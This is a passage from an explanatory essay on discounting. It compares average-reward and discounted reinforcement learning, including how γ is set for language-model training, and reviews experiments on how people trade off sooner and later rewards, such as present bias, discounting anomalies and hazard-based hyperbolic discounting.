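| 0.9 | 0.12 | 26.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 268 |
| 0.999 | 0.51 | 1,434 |

At a reward rate of about 2.6, the constant part of the values would be about 260 at γ = 0.99 and 2,600 at γ = 0.999. So when training ended, the ordinary agent's estimates had reached the right size in the first case but were probably still rising in the second.

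Ordinary Q-learning was also sensitive to adding the same number to every reward, which doesn't affect how policies rank in a continuing task. When Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 4 or 8, the ordinary agent's learning changed substantially, while the centred agent's hardly changed. In two control tasks, moving a puck to changing targets and balancing a pendulum, the ordinary agent's performance rose with γ and then fell, while the centred agent's didn't fall. In a game of catching fruit, a high γ didn't hurt ordinary Q-learning until the experimenters subtracted 2 from every reward.

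*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centring raised reward rates for larger networks on simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, with average gains of 8.5, 22, 51 and 158 per cent for different algorithms. The largest figure may overstate the improvement, because a percentage gain can be huge if the original rate was close to zero.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested their method against three earlier average-reward algorithms on standard control tasks and found that it earned a higher average reward. They also report that discounted SAC does badly on MuJoCo's Swimmer task at the usual γ of 0.99. It can solve the task after careful tuning of γ, but small changes in its value still make a large difference.

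Kazemi and colleagues used differential Q-learning for goals such as repeatedly returning to a charging station. Whether an agent achieves such a goal doesn't depend on any finite initial part of its run, so average reward suits these goals well. Their agents reliably found optimal policies without resets, including in tasks where earlier discounted approaches failed. When resets were allowed, training times were similar.

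These results are good evidence for subtracting the average reward in continuing tasks. They are weaker evidence for abandoning discounting, since discounted methods that also subtract the average gain most of the same benefit. The choice of γ still matters for a greedy agent, though, and on the queueing task no discounting worked best.

### What the proofs cover

Average-reward methods lack the contraction property that makes discounted methods converge, so their convergence is harder to prove, and some proofs turned out to be wrong. Yu and colleagues report that the original analysis of relative-value Q-learning relied on an unproven claim about stability, and that later papers by Wan, Naik and Sutton argued the same point incorrectly. Yu, Wan and Sutton have since repaired the proofs.

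Their 2025 results also cover more problems. Earlier proofs required the differential values to be unique apart from an added constant. This requirement fails if, for example, an agent has two equally good places to stay and moving between them reduces its reward. Yu and colleagues prove that relative-value Q-learning still converges to the set of solutions. With further conditions on step sizes and on how often the agent updates each estimate, it converges to a single solution. Chance events during learning determine which one, but every solution leads to an optimal policy. The proof extends to actions of different lengths, which the agent estimates as it learns.

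Yu and Heidt deal with problems in which some mistakes are permanent. Their algorithm needs to know which states can follow which, but not the probabilities. It divides the states into regions within which the agent can always return to any state it leaves, and runs relative-value Q-learning in each. Ordinary Q-learning then decides whether the agent should stay in a region or leave it. The estimates converge to the best attainable average reward from each state, and after a finite time the algorithm produces only optimal policies. However, it may need data from several runs, because an agent that cannot return to a region, such as a robot that has slid from a plateau into a valley, can learn nothing more about it.

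All these guarantees are for agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action. The 2019 argument against discounting applies to agents that can't do this, so the case for average reward is weakest for the agents that the guarantees cover. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) identifies one way that updates differ when an agent uses a network instead of a table. In a table, an error of 1.8 with a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate by exactly 0.18. In a network, the same update changes shared parameters, so the estimate may move by a different amount. With a linear function, the change is multiplied by the squared length of the vector that describes the state and action. If the squared length is 4, the estimate moves by 0.72.

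The agent can then update ĝ using either the error it calculated or the error implied by how far its estimate moved. In tests on a pendulum task and the Atari game Breakout, Rojas and Lee found that the two errors differed more in larger, less linear networks. They also found that the choice between them can affect how well differential Q-learning and reward centring perform.

Step sizes also cause problems. Kim, Cho and Laber (2025), in *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, estimated the values of a fixed policy in a world of 100 states. Learning was slow with step sizes below 0.2, and at 1.8 the estimates oscillated without improving. Their method calculates each correction from the new estimate instead of the old one, and solving for the new estimate shortens the step. For ĝ, a step size of 1.8 becomes 1.8/(1 + 1.8) ≈ 0.64. The method works over a much wider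 range of step sizes, and Kim and colleagues prove error bounds for it when the values are represented by a linear function instead of a table.

### How developers set γ

Adamczyk and colleagues note that discounting remains the norm in work on games and simulated robots. Developers often keep the default γ of 0.99, whether or not a horizon of 100 steps suits the task.

Reinforcement learning on language models is different because training usually consists of episodes. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often receives a single reward at the end, for example for solving a mathematics problem. The total reward is finite without discounting, so developers often set γ to 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer would have a weight of only about 0.00004 at the first token. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer would be worth 0.61 if it took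 500 tokens and 0.14 if it took 2,000, so the model would learn to be brief even if developers didn't want that. Discounting also wouldn't make the final reward less noisy relative to its size, because it shrinks the signal and the noise in the same proportion.

Average-reward methods don't suit such episodes. Naik and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average of −1 would make every reward zero, and the agent would have no reason to reach the goal. Similarly, subtracting 0.001 for every token would take a full point from a 1,000-token answer, as much as it might get for being correct. The nearest safe equivalent is to subtract a baseline from the score of the whole answer.

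Episode length can still matter. In 2019, Naik and colleagues described tasks with extremely long episodes as "episodic in name only", because an agent has to learn from rare rewards. A model that works for days on one program has a final score to aim for. If a model monitors a computer network indefinitely, there is no final score, and its developers must again choose between a discount factor and average reward.

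## How do people trade off near and distant rewards?

Engineers can choose an agent's objective, but researchers have to infer people's objectives from their choices. In the standard experiment, people choose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, such as $500 today or $550 in a year. Someone who discounts exponentially wants the same percentage increase for every year of delay, no matter when that year begins. If they value money in proportion to its amount and are indifferent between those two payments, they should also be indifferent between $500 in ten years and $550 in eleven, and between $500 today and $605 in two years.

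The average-reward criterion predicts indifference to any finite delay, because a single payment never changes a long-run average. It is also indifferent to the amount, so it needs a tie-break. Under the bias criterion, which compares totals when averages are equal, the person takes the $550 however late it comes. (The prediction changes if waiting uses up time in which the person could earn something else, but in most of these experiments people go about their lives as usual.)

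### Naming a price for waiting

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as attractive to them as $15 now. *Exponential discounting anomalies*, by Collins, reports median answers of $30 in three months, $60 in a year and $100 in three years. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. If the rate were constant, someone who wanted $30 after three months would want $240 after a year and $61,440 after three years.

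Curved utility doesn't necessarily remove this pattern. If utility is the square root of money, all three rates halve, so they still fall with delay. The simple hyperbolic formula, amount/(1 + k × delay), fits better, but not exactly. It assumes a single value of k for each person, but the three answers require values of 4, 3 and 1.9 per year.

Complete patience fits these answers even worse, since a completely patient person would wait three years for any amount above $15. But these are median answers to hypothetical questions, and they don't show how many individuals depart from a constant discount rate.

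### Five anomalies in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sooner and later payments. Each person first chose between about 10 per cent of their country's average monthly household income now and 110 per cent of that sum in a year, which in the United States meant $500 or $550. For those who took the money now, the later payment rose to $600 and then $750. For those who chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. The researchers repeated the questions with payments to make instead of receive, and with amounts ten times as large. They then used each person's answers to set the amounts in further questions.

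They looked for five anomalies, four of which George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had described in 1992:

| Anomaly | One preference | A second preference that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute magnitude | $500 now over $550 in a year | $5,500 in a year over $5,000 now |
| Gain–loss asymmetry | Receiving $500 now over receiving $550 in a year | Paying $500 now over paying $550 in a year |
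| Delay–speedup asymmetry | $500 now over waiting a year for an extra $50 | Waiting a year for $550 over giving up $50 to have the money now |
| Present bias | $500 now over $550 in a year | $550 in two years over $500 in one year |
| Subadditivity | Wanting 20 per cent more for each of two one-year delays | Accepting less than 44 per cent more for a single two-year delay |

People tend to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, which violates the assumption that the discount rate doesn't depend on the amount. Benhabib and colleagues (2009) note that researchers have documented this absolute magnitude effect extensively since Thaler's study. The effect is not decisive evidence against exponential discounting, because some utility functions allow it, and so does a fixed cost of waiting. For example, someone who subtracts $60 from any delayed payment for the bother of waiting would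 take $500 now over $550 later, but would wait for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 now.

People discount gains more heavily than losses, a pattern called gain–loss asymmetry. If people discounted both equally, anyone who prefers receiving $500 now to $550 in a year would also prefer paying a $550 bill in a year to paying $500 now. Loss aversion, the tendency to weight losses more heavily than gains, can't explain the asymmetry by itself. If losses count double, both ways of paying the bill become twice as bad, so the preference between them doesn't change.

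Delay–speedup asymmetry is harder to explain with any theory in which choices depend only on rewards and their dates, because the delay and speedup questions both offer $500 now or $550 in a year and differ only in wording.

Present bias, also called the common-difference effect, violates stationarity because adding a year to the wait for both rewards changes which one people choose. But the people studied answered on a single occasion, so their answers can't show whether they would later abandon a plan.

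Subadditivity rules out hyperbolic discounting as well as exponential. If every delay has a fixed weight, the discount over two years must equal the discount over the first year times the discount over the second, however the weights change with delay.

Ruggeri and colleagues found that 54 per cent of participants showed at least one anomaly, 33 per cent showed several and 2 per cent showed four. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common anomaly overall, found in 40.1 per cent of participants, and the most common in 49 of the 61 countries. Absolute magnitude appeared in 13.8 per cent of participants and subadditivity, which had stricter criteria, in 10.7 per cent. Every anomaly appeared in every country.

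The other 46 per cent showed none of the five anomalies, but they may not be exponential discounters. Someone who always takes gains at once and puts off payments never contradicts themselves, however their discount rate changes with delay. The questions were also coarse. With the $500 and $550 in the table, a person who discounts by 1/(1 + k × delay in years) shows present bias only if k is between 0.10 and about 0.11. At k = 0.15, they take the sooner payment both times. Ruggeri and colleagues adjusted some amounts to each person's answers, but only in a few large steps, because they preferred testing many anomalies briefly to measuring one precisely.

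Careless answers could instead raise the figures by creating anomalies. The researchers discarded nearly half of their original 25,877 responses, many because the person had rushed, left the survey unfinished or failed an attention check. That check asked people to choose between receiving 10 per cent of a month's income now and paying the same amount in a year.

All the choices were hypothetical, and people might choose differently for real money. This may matter less than it seems, because *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) combined 81 estimates of present bias and found no significant difference between real and hypothetical choices.

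People's circumstances also affected their answers. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient), country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries explained no more than a fifth of the variation in scores. People with more assets were generally more patient. Where inflation was extremely high, people discounted gains very heavily but not payments, and they showed fewer anomalies of every type except gain–loss asymmetry. If $550 will buy much less in a year, taking $500 now is sensible even for a patient person, so a survey like this can't measure patience separately from expected prices.

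### Do people change their plans?

To see whether people break their plans, researchers have to ask the same people again. Halevy gave first-year students in Vancouver lists of choices between $100 and a payment one week later, which ranged from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. In one list the $100 was available immediately, and in another it came four weeks later. After four weeks, the students chose again between $100 that day and a payment the next week. A second set of lists used $10 instead of $100. The choices were for real money, though only a few students in each class were paid at the $100 level.

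On average, the 117 students in the main experiment wanted $103.68 to wait a week for an immediate $100. When they planned four weeks ahead they wanted $104.21, and when the day came they wanted $104.92. Average choices were therefore close to stationary, and the small increase between plan and action was not statistically significant. (For an immediate $10 they wanted $10.59, a premium of 5.9 per cent against 3.7 per cent, so the magnitude effect appeared with real money as well.)

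Individual students varied much more than these averages suggest:

| Properties that a student's $100 choices satisfied | Students |
|---|---|
| Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency | 41 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Time consistency only | 15 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

In all, 56 students, or 48 per cent, kept to their plans exactly, and nearly 60 per cent kept to them within $1. The usual explanation for broken plans is that people apply the same present-biased weights afresh at each date. Students who do this would be in the "time invariance only" row, but only 3 of the 12 students there leaned toward the present. A one-off test would have missed the 25 students who made stationary choices but later changed their minds, and wrongly flagged the 15 whose choices weren't stationary but who kept to their plans.

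Of the 61 students who changed their minds, 37 became less patient than they had planned and 24 became more patient. That split is not significantly different from the even split we would expect if the changes were random. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar results. In other studies that Halevy reviews, the share of people whose impatience falls with delay ranges from 17 to 54 per cent.

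### Money can be saved and borrowed

Discounting theories are about the enjoyment or effort people experience at each date, but these experiments offer money, which people can move between dates. Miller and Yampolskiy showed that someone who can borrow and lend freely at a single interest rate should discount money at that rate, however patient they are.

Choices between money now and money later reveal a little more about people's patience when saving and borrowing have different interest rates. Suppose savings earn 2 per cent a year, loans cost 20 per cent, and someone can have $500 now or a larger sum in a year. If the later sum is less than $510, they should take the $500, because it would grow to $510 in the bank. If it is more than $600, they should wait, because they could borrow $500 today and repay $600 from the later sum. Their choice can reveal something about their patience only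 if the later sum is between $510 and $600.

A present-biased person with a credit card might therefore show no present bias over money. A patient person who is short of cash might show a lot, and Halevy's data fit this possibility. In the main experiment, 25 students chose the immediate $100 every time on one of the lists, even when the alternative was $110 a week later. Only 4 of them made the same choices about immediate money on both occasions, as one would expect if the others were short of cash on only one.

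However, most people don't seem to treat such choices as loans. A premium of 3.7 per cent a week compounds to more than 500 per cent a year, far above ordinary borrowing costs. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) mentions an earlier experiment in which Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams explained the borrowing argument to participants and told them the market interest rates, which had only a small effect. Choices about money therefore reflect more than market rates. Besides impatience, they could reflect distrust, a shortage of cash or a habit of considering each choice in isolation.

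### Choices about work and food

Augenblick and colleagues avoided the problem by having people schedule work, which they couldn't save or borrow. Over seven weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and played partial games of Tetris, with each task taking just under a minute. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. The exchange rate varied by question, so each task done in week 2 might remove half a task or one and a half tasks from week 3. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, without seeing their earlier answers. They had to do a minimum amount of work on every date, so they had to log in even if they put tasks off. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7, so the schedule didn't affect their pay.

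The 80 students in the main analysis planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2 but chose only 24.1, or 9 per cent fewer, when the day came. The same students also divided $20 between dates three weeks apart, with any immediate payment made in cash. They allocated about 50 cents more to the sooner date when it was the day of the decision, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

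To compare the two results, Augenblick and colleagues used the quasi-hyperbolic model, which gives rewards or costs in successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β multiplies every weight after the first. When β is 1, the weights are exponential, and lower values of β mean more present bias. The weights 1, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.3645 in Galperti and Strulovici's example correspond to β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

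β was about 0.89 for effort and between 0.97 and 0.99 for money. Given the students' estimated effort costs, someone with a β of 0.89 who planned 25 tasks in each of two weeks, with tasks traded one for one between them, would do only 21 or 22 in the first week and leave the rest for the second. The effort and money measures were almost uncorrelated across students in the first three weeks, so a student's choices about money did little to predict whether they would put off work.

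Before a second round, the students could choose to make their early schedule much more likely to count than their later one. When this commitment was free, 59 per cent took it, but hardly anyone would pay more than 25 cents for it. Those who took it had earlier cut an average of 3.6 tasks from their plans, compared with 0.9 for the others. This suggests that some present-biased people know they are likely to change their minds, like Strotz's sophisticated planner.

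Halevy doubts that the experiment isolates a difference between effort and money. The students made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online, but made all their decisions about money in the laboratory. They also knew that a random draw would decide which schedule counted, and that the odds favoured the later one. In a replication without those uneven odds, the change in planned effort was significant only at high task rates.

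Random draws may also hide some of the temptation to put work off, since students know they might not have to do the work. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. In another effort experiment, Gibson tested how people responded to information about their past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the sole cause of broken plans and were consistent with over-optimism.

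Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, studied 697 low-income high-school students in China over several weeks and found strong present bias for both food and money. When the students chose on the day itself, they took 4.2 per cent more food and 7 per cent more money at the sooner date than when they chose in advance. Present bias for food was moderately correlated with present bias for money, and choices about money better predicted smoking, drinking, body mass index and school results. Berkeley students may show little present bias for money partly because they can wait for it more easily than poorer teenagers can.

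### How strong is present bias?

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019; final version 2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All the experiments asked people to divide a budget between two dates, as Augenblick and colleagues did. The average β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort.

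Researchers who expect to find present bias may be less likely to report results without it. Imai and colleagues found modest evidence of this selective reporting, which appeared stronger in the effort studies. Two of their correction methods gave estimates of 0.90 and 0.93 for β in effort, but a third gave 0.99, so the evidence for present bias in effort is less secure than the uncorrected average suggests.

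Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, drew on 86 studies that used a wider range of methods. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated a β of 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards they estimated 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for other rewards such as consumption.

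| Source | β for money | β for effort or other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97–0.99 | 0.89 (effort) |
| Imai and colleagues, before correction | 0.98–0.99 | 0.88–0.91 (effort) |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | 0.94 | 0.75 (all non-monetary rewards) |

Estimates for money average near 1 but differ widely between studies. In the 2021 version of their analysis, Cheung and colleagues found significant present bias in 57 per cent of the estimates for money, no significant bias in 36 per cent and a bias toward the future in 7 per cent. Present bias was stronger among adults in general than among university students.

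How soon the "immediate" payment arrives also matters. Experimenters often delay even the sooner payment by some hours to make both payments equally convenient and trustworthy, and *How Soon is Now?* raises the possibility that these small delays hide present bias. Imai and colleagues found lower values of β when people received the immediate payment before leaving the experiment than when they received it later the same day. But the delays can't be the whole explanation, since Augenblick and colleagues paid cash on the spot and still found little present bias for money.

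Present bias of this size explains little of the discounting in Thaler's survey. With β = 0.938 and no other discounting, $15 now is worth the same as $16 at any later date. Thaler's median respondent wanted $30 to wait three months. Either these people discounted steeply for other reasons, or their answers to hypothetical questions overstated what they would demand.

### From seconds to days

If each person had a single discount rate, their choices over seconds would predict their choices over months. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, tested 63 students in Shanghai. In every task the sooner option was 4 coins immediately, and the later option varied in size and delay. One task described delays of seconds in words. Another used sounds instead, as in experiments on animals, with a higher pitch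 for a larger reward and a slower pulse for a longer wait. In both, the students waited through the delays they chose. A third task offered delays of days, such as 8 coins in 30 days, and the students were paid for one of their decisions, chosen at random.

Students who were patient in one task tended to be patient in the others. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the students rank in the same order on both tasks, was 0.71 between the two tasks with short delays. It was 0.49 between the tasks with delays of seconds and days when both used words, and 0.30 between the task with sounds and the one with delays of days. Patience over seconds therefore predicts patience over weeks, but imperfectly. These results don't cover delays of years.

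Lukinova and colleagues found that the discount rates themselves changed dramatically with the time scale. Suppose a student values a coin that arrives in 20 seconds half as much as a coin now. At the same rate, the hyperbolic formula would make a coin that arrives tomorrow worth about 1/4,300 of a coin today, and exponential discounting would make it worth practically nothing. People who dislike waiting 20 seconds will often wait days for a larger reward, so no single rate per second describes both choices. Part of the reason may be that students have to sit through a wait in the laboratory but can do other things while they wait for a bank transfer.

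### Saving the best for last

Exponential discounting and average reward both add up rewards, so they assume, as Koopmans did, that the value of each reward doesn't depend on the others. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found that this assumption fails when people see their options as sequences. People also may not want the better reward sooner. In an earlier survey of Harvard undergraduates, 86 per cent preferred a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant to one at a local Greek restaurant. Those students were more inclined to postpone the French dinner when it was paired with a Greek dinner on another date than when it was offered alone.

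People show the same preference when choosing between salaries. In 1991, Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman asked people to choose between a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years and one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Eighty-three per cent chose the rising salary. If both salaries change by $1,000 a year, each totals $125,000, or $25,000 a year on average, so an agent that maximises the average would be indifferent. A discounting agent would choose the falling salary, which is worth about $1,700 more at a yearly discount factor of 0.9.

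The majority's choice is even harder to explain because people can save. Someone with the falling salary could put aside $4,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second, then withdraw $2,000 in the fourth and $4,000 in the fifth. They could then spend exactly what the rising salary would have allowed and keep the interest. Some people may compare each year with the one before and dislike a decline, while others may doubt that they would save the money. Most evidence that people prefer improvement comes from wages, meals and other experiences, and it is less clear whether they also prefer it in a series of payments with no stated source.

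## Is the hyperbolic pattern a preference, a response to risk, or a mistake?

When people choose between sums of money, the discount rate that their choices imply usually falls as the delay grows. One explanation is that they want immediate rewards more than any later ones. Another is that they are allowing for the risk that a promised reward never arrives. They may also simply be bad at working out what a delayed payment is worth. All three can produce much the same curve, but they differ in what they predict elsewhere:

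| Test | Preference for the present | Unknown risk | Mistakes in valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the delay but keep the arithmetic | Pattern disappears | Pattern disappears | Pattern remains |
| Make the later payment certain | Pattern remains | Pattern disappears | Pattern remains |
| Add the same delay to both payments | More patience | More patience | No systematic change |
| Ask again when the date arrives | Less patience than planned | Same choice as planned | Changes in either direction |
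| Offer a way to bind oneself | People who foresee the problem will pay | Nobody pays | People pay only by mistake |

### A preference for the present

The usual model of such a preference is the quasi-hyperbolic, or β–δ, model, which applies an extra factor β to everything after the present. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took it from a model of how much each generation cares about later ones and applied it to the conflict between a person's present and future selves. The β–δ model's weights approximate a hyperbola but are nearly as easy to work with as exponential ones.

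The conflict arises because the day after tomorrow gets δ times the weight of tomorrow when the person plans today, but only βδ times when they choose tomorrow. Laibson (2018) illustrates the model with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so that everything after today counts half as much. Suppose a chore takes away 4 units of enjoyment on the day and brings 6 the day after. Doing it today is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and doing it tomorrow is worth (−4 + 6)/2 = 1. The person therefore plans to do it tomorrow, and makes the same plan every day. If they foresee this, they should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit today to force themselves to do the chore tomorrow, whereas an exponential discounter would give up nothing.

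How much people should pay for commitment depends on β. With δ = 1, a person puts off a chore that takes effort worth c and later brings a benefit worth b only if βb is less than c. Committing in advance is worth β(b − c) to them at that point, which is less than (1 − β)c because βb is less than c. At β = 0.89, the estimate for effort in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, that is less than 11 per cent of c. People who don't foresee that they will change their minds would pay nothing. The fact that hardly anyone in that experiment would pay more than 25 cents for commitment is therefore weak evidence against present bias.

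Laibson argued that people often bind themselves indirectly, by putting their savings where they can't reach them quickly. In his 1997 model, a consumer has two accounts with the same return, one of which requires a period's notice for withdrawals. A present-biased consumer uses the slow account to limit what they can spend next period, so their spending follows their income closely. Faster access to savings can make them worse off, which would never happen to an exponential discounter.

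American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, and over two-thirds of that was in assets that are hard to sell quickly, including pensions, homes and land. But people also buy homes to live in, and many pensions have tax advantages, so these holdings are weak evidence about self-control. The scarcity of explicit savings contracts is equally hard to interpret. Laibson notes that American courts generally won't enforce a penalty on someone who breaks a promise to save, so even people who want such a contract may be unable to get one.

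### Averaging over an unknown hazard

As in Shapley's games, a known, constant hazard rate λ leads to exponential discounting, because a promised reward survives for a time t with probability e^(−λt). In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that discounting is no longer exponential if the person doesn't know λ. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that the person should then weight each possible hazard rate by the probability that it is the true one.

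For example, suppose a borrower is equally likely to be reliable, with a 1 per cent chance of defaulting each month, or unreliable, with a 30 per cent chance. The chance of default in the first month is 15.5 per cent. But if the borrower hasn't defaulted after a year, they are almost certainly reliable, and the chance of default in the next month is 1.4 per cent. A lender should therefore discount heavily between now and next month, but very little between month 12 and month 13.

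Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, describes the case that gives an exact hyperbola. The person's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so low hazards are the most likely and the probability density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average chance that the reward survives until t is

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ

with λ running from zero to infinity. The integral on the right is 1/(t + 1/k), so the result is

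(1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the simple hyperbolic formula, where k is now the average hazard rate the person expects. The discounting is exponential for each possible hazard rate and becomes hyperbolic only when averaged over all of them.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a more general version. If beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution with mean m and shape n, the weight on a reward after a delay t is (1 + mt/n)^(−n). A higher n means less uncertainty about the hazard. At n = 1 the formula is the simple hyperbola, and as n grows it approaches an exponential. With an average hazard of 10 per cent a year, the weights are:

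| Delay | n = 1 (hyperbola) | n = 4 | Known hazard (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 50 years | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.007 |

The curves are almost identical for the first year, so uncertainty about a hazard of this size can't explain the steep short-run discounting in Thaler's survey. The average hazard would have to be much higher to explain it.

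The same reasoning applies to interest rates. Said cites Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos, who showed in 2009 that the correct discount curve is approximately hyperbolic at long delays if interest rates follow a certain kind of random walk.

### Why unknown risk doesn't break plans

Sozou's theory explains why people who choose today are more patient about distant pairs of rewards than about near ones, but not why they switch to the sooner reward as it approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that the theory predicts people will become more patient over time, because a reward that has survived so far is probably safer than it first seemed.

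A person choosing between 10 on one day and 15 the next, with an unknown hazard that averages 1 per day, weights each payment by 1/(1 + delay). They take the 10 if it is available immediately, but plan to wait for the 15 if the payments are due in ten and eleven days. If neither payment has fallen through by day 10, they then expect a hazard of only 1/11 per day, so the 15 is worth 15 × 11/12 = 13.75 and they still wait. They are time-consistent, like Lattimore and Hutter's agent with hyperbolic weights fixed to calendar dates. The theory therefore can't explain why the Berkeley students chose less work when the day came than they had planned.

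Dasgupta and Maskin suggest a different kind of risk that does cause reversals. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are more valuable but will probably ripen later. Either crop might ripen early, and crows might eat it first.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 15 and due on day 20. The hazard from crows is 10 per cent a day, and each crop has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before it is due. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 5.6 and the raspberries 4.7, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened by day 9, the raspberries have an expected value of 9.1 and the blackberries 7.8, so it should switch to the raspberries. Each day without ripe fruit reduces the chance of an early meal, and this matters more for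 the larger meal.

The switch is sensible for the bird. But Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have turned this rule into an urge, which can mislead people when payments arrive on fixed dates. If so, what began as a response to risk would now work as a preference, and it would persist in an experiment with guaranteed payments.

### Risk, growth and the size of the discount

Tannira and Bettencourt treat risk as one part of a wider framework. Their rule is to wait as long as the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the person's discount rate. For example, a reward that increases by the same amount every year doubles between years 1 and 2 but grows by only about 5 per cent between years 20 and 21. Someone who discounts at 5 per cent a year should collect it at year 20.

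Only the difference between the two rates matters, so slower reward growth looks the same as steeper discounting. Inflation caused this problem in Ruggeri and colleagues' survey. Someone who takes $100 today over $104 in a year might discount at 6 per cent a year, or at 2 per cent while expecting 4 per cent inflation. Food spoils, so people may seem more impatient about food than money even if they discount both at the same rate.

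Uncertainty about the size of a reward has a similar effect. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's models, it lowers the effective growth rate by half the person's risk aversion times the variance of growth. An investment that grows by 6 per cent a year on average, with a volatility of 20 per cent, is worth 2 per cent a year to someone with a risk aversion of 2. Risk aversion in the model rises sharply near subsistence. If it is 2 for a rich person, it is 4 for someone with twice the subsistence income and 22 for someone 10 per cent above subsistence. Poor people may therefore seem very impatient because a bad outcome could leave them below subsistence.

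The framework could also explain gain–loss asymmetry. If people dread a future loss, the wait itself is unpleasant. Suppose their discount rate is 5 per cent a year and a year of dread is as bad as making the loss 2.5 per cent larger. They would then discount losses at only 2.5 per cent a year over short delays. If a year of dread were worse than making the loss 5 per cent larger, they would prefer to take the loss immediately.

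The risk of death, the most obvious hazard, is far too low to explain observed discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates one to two orders of magnitude lower than those measured in people and animals. The death rate in their retirement example is about 0.7 per cent a year at age 65, and the same formula gives less than 0.1 per cent at age 25. A young adult who prefers $500 now to $550 in a year gives up a 10 per cent return. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that volatile rewards, poverty and missed opportunities account for much of the gap, but they haven't measured these effects in the people whose discount rates they want to explain. They also say they don't derive the sudden drop in weight after the present that defines the β–δ model.

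A better test is to measure risk and discounting separately. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits Sozou's theory into two assumptions. The first is that people think the chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that they value the reward at its expected value, which rules out a dislike of waiting itself. If people discount a delayed payment they believe is certain, the theory is incomplete.

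### The same curve without any delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested for mistakes by removing the delay. In an ordinary question, a person chose between, for example, $42 in 12 months and various smaller sums today. In the matching "mirror" question, they chose between $42 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 per cent each time, and the same smaller sums. Mirror payments came immediately, and the instructions stressed this repeatedly. Both questions call for repeated discounting, but a mirror question has one correct answer, however patient the person is. For example, $50 shrunk 12 times is worth about $30.63.

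The 500 participants answered 18 questions of each kind, in random order. A fifth of the participants could receive a bonus that depended on their mirror choices. The questions about delays were hypothetical, which allowed delays of up to seven years. Enke and colleagues based their main comparison on the task each person did first, so that one task could not influence the other. The delay task came first for 254 people and the mirror task for 246.

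People undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. Their answers therefore implied very steep discounting over the first few steps and much less over later ones, as with real delays. Implied yearly impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay and by 4.8 points, or 86 per cent as much, for each additional 12 shrinking steps.

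It is easy to see how a mistake could produce this curve. Suppose someone's answers are always halfway between the correct value and half the original payment:

| Number of steps | Correct share of the payment | Answer | Implied discount per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 73% | 27% |
| 12 | 61% | 56% | 4.8% |
| 84 | 3% | 27% | 1.6% |

The true discount is 4 per cent at every step, but the answers don't change enough with the number of steps, so the implied discount per step falls as the number of steps grows.

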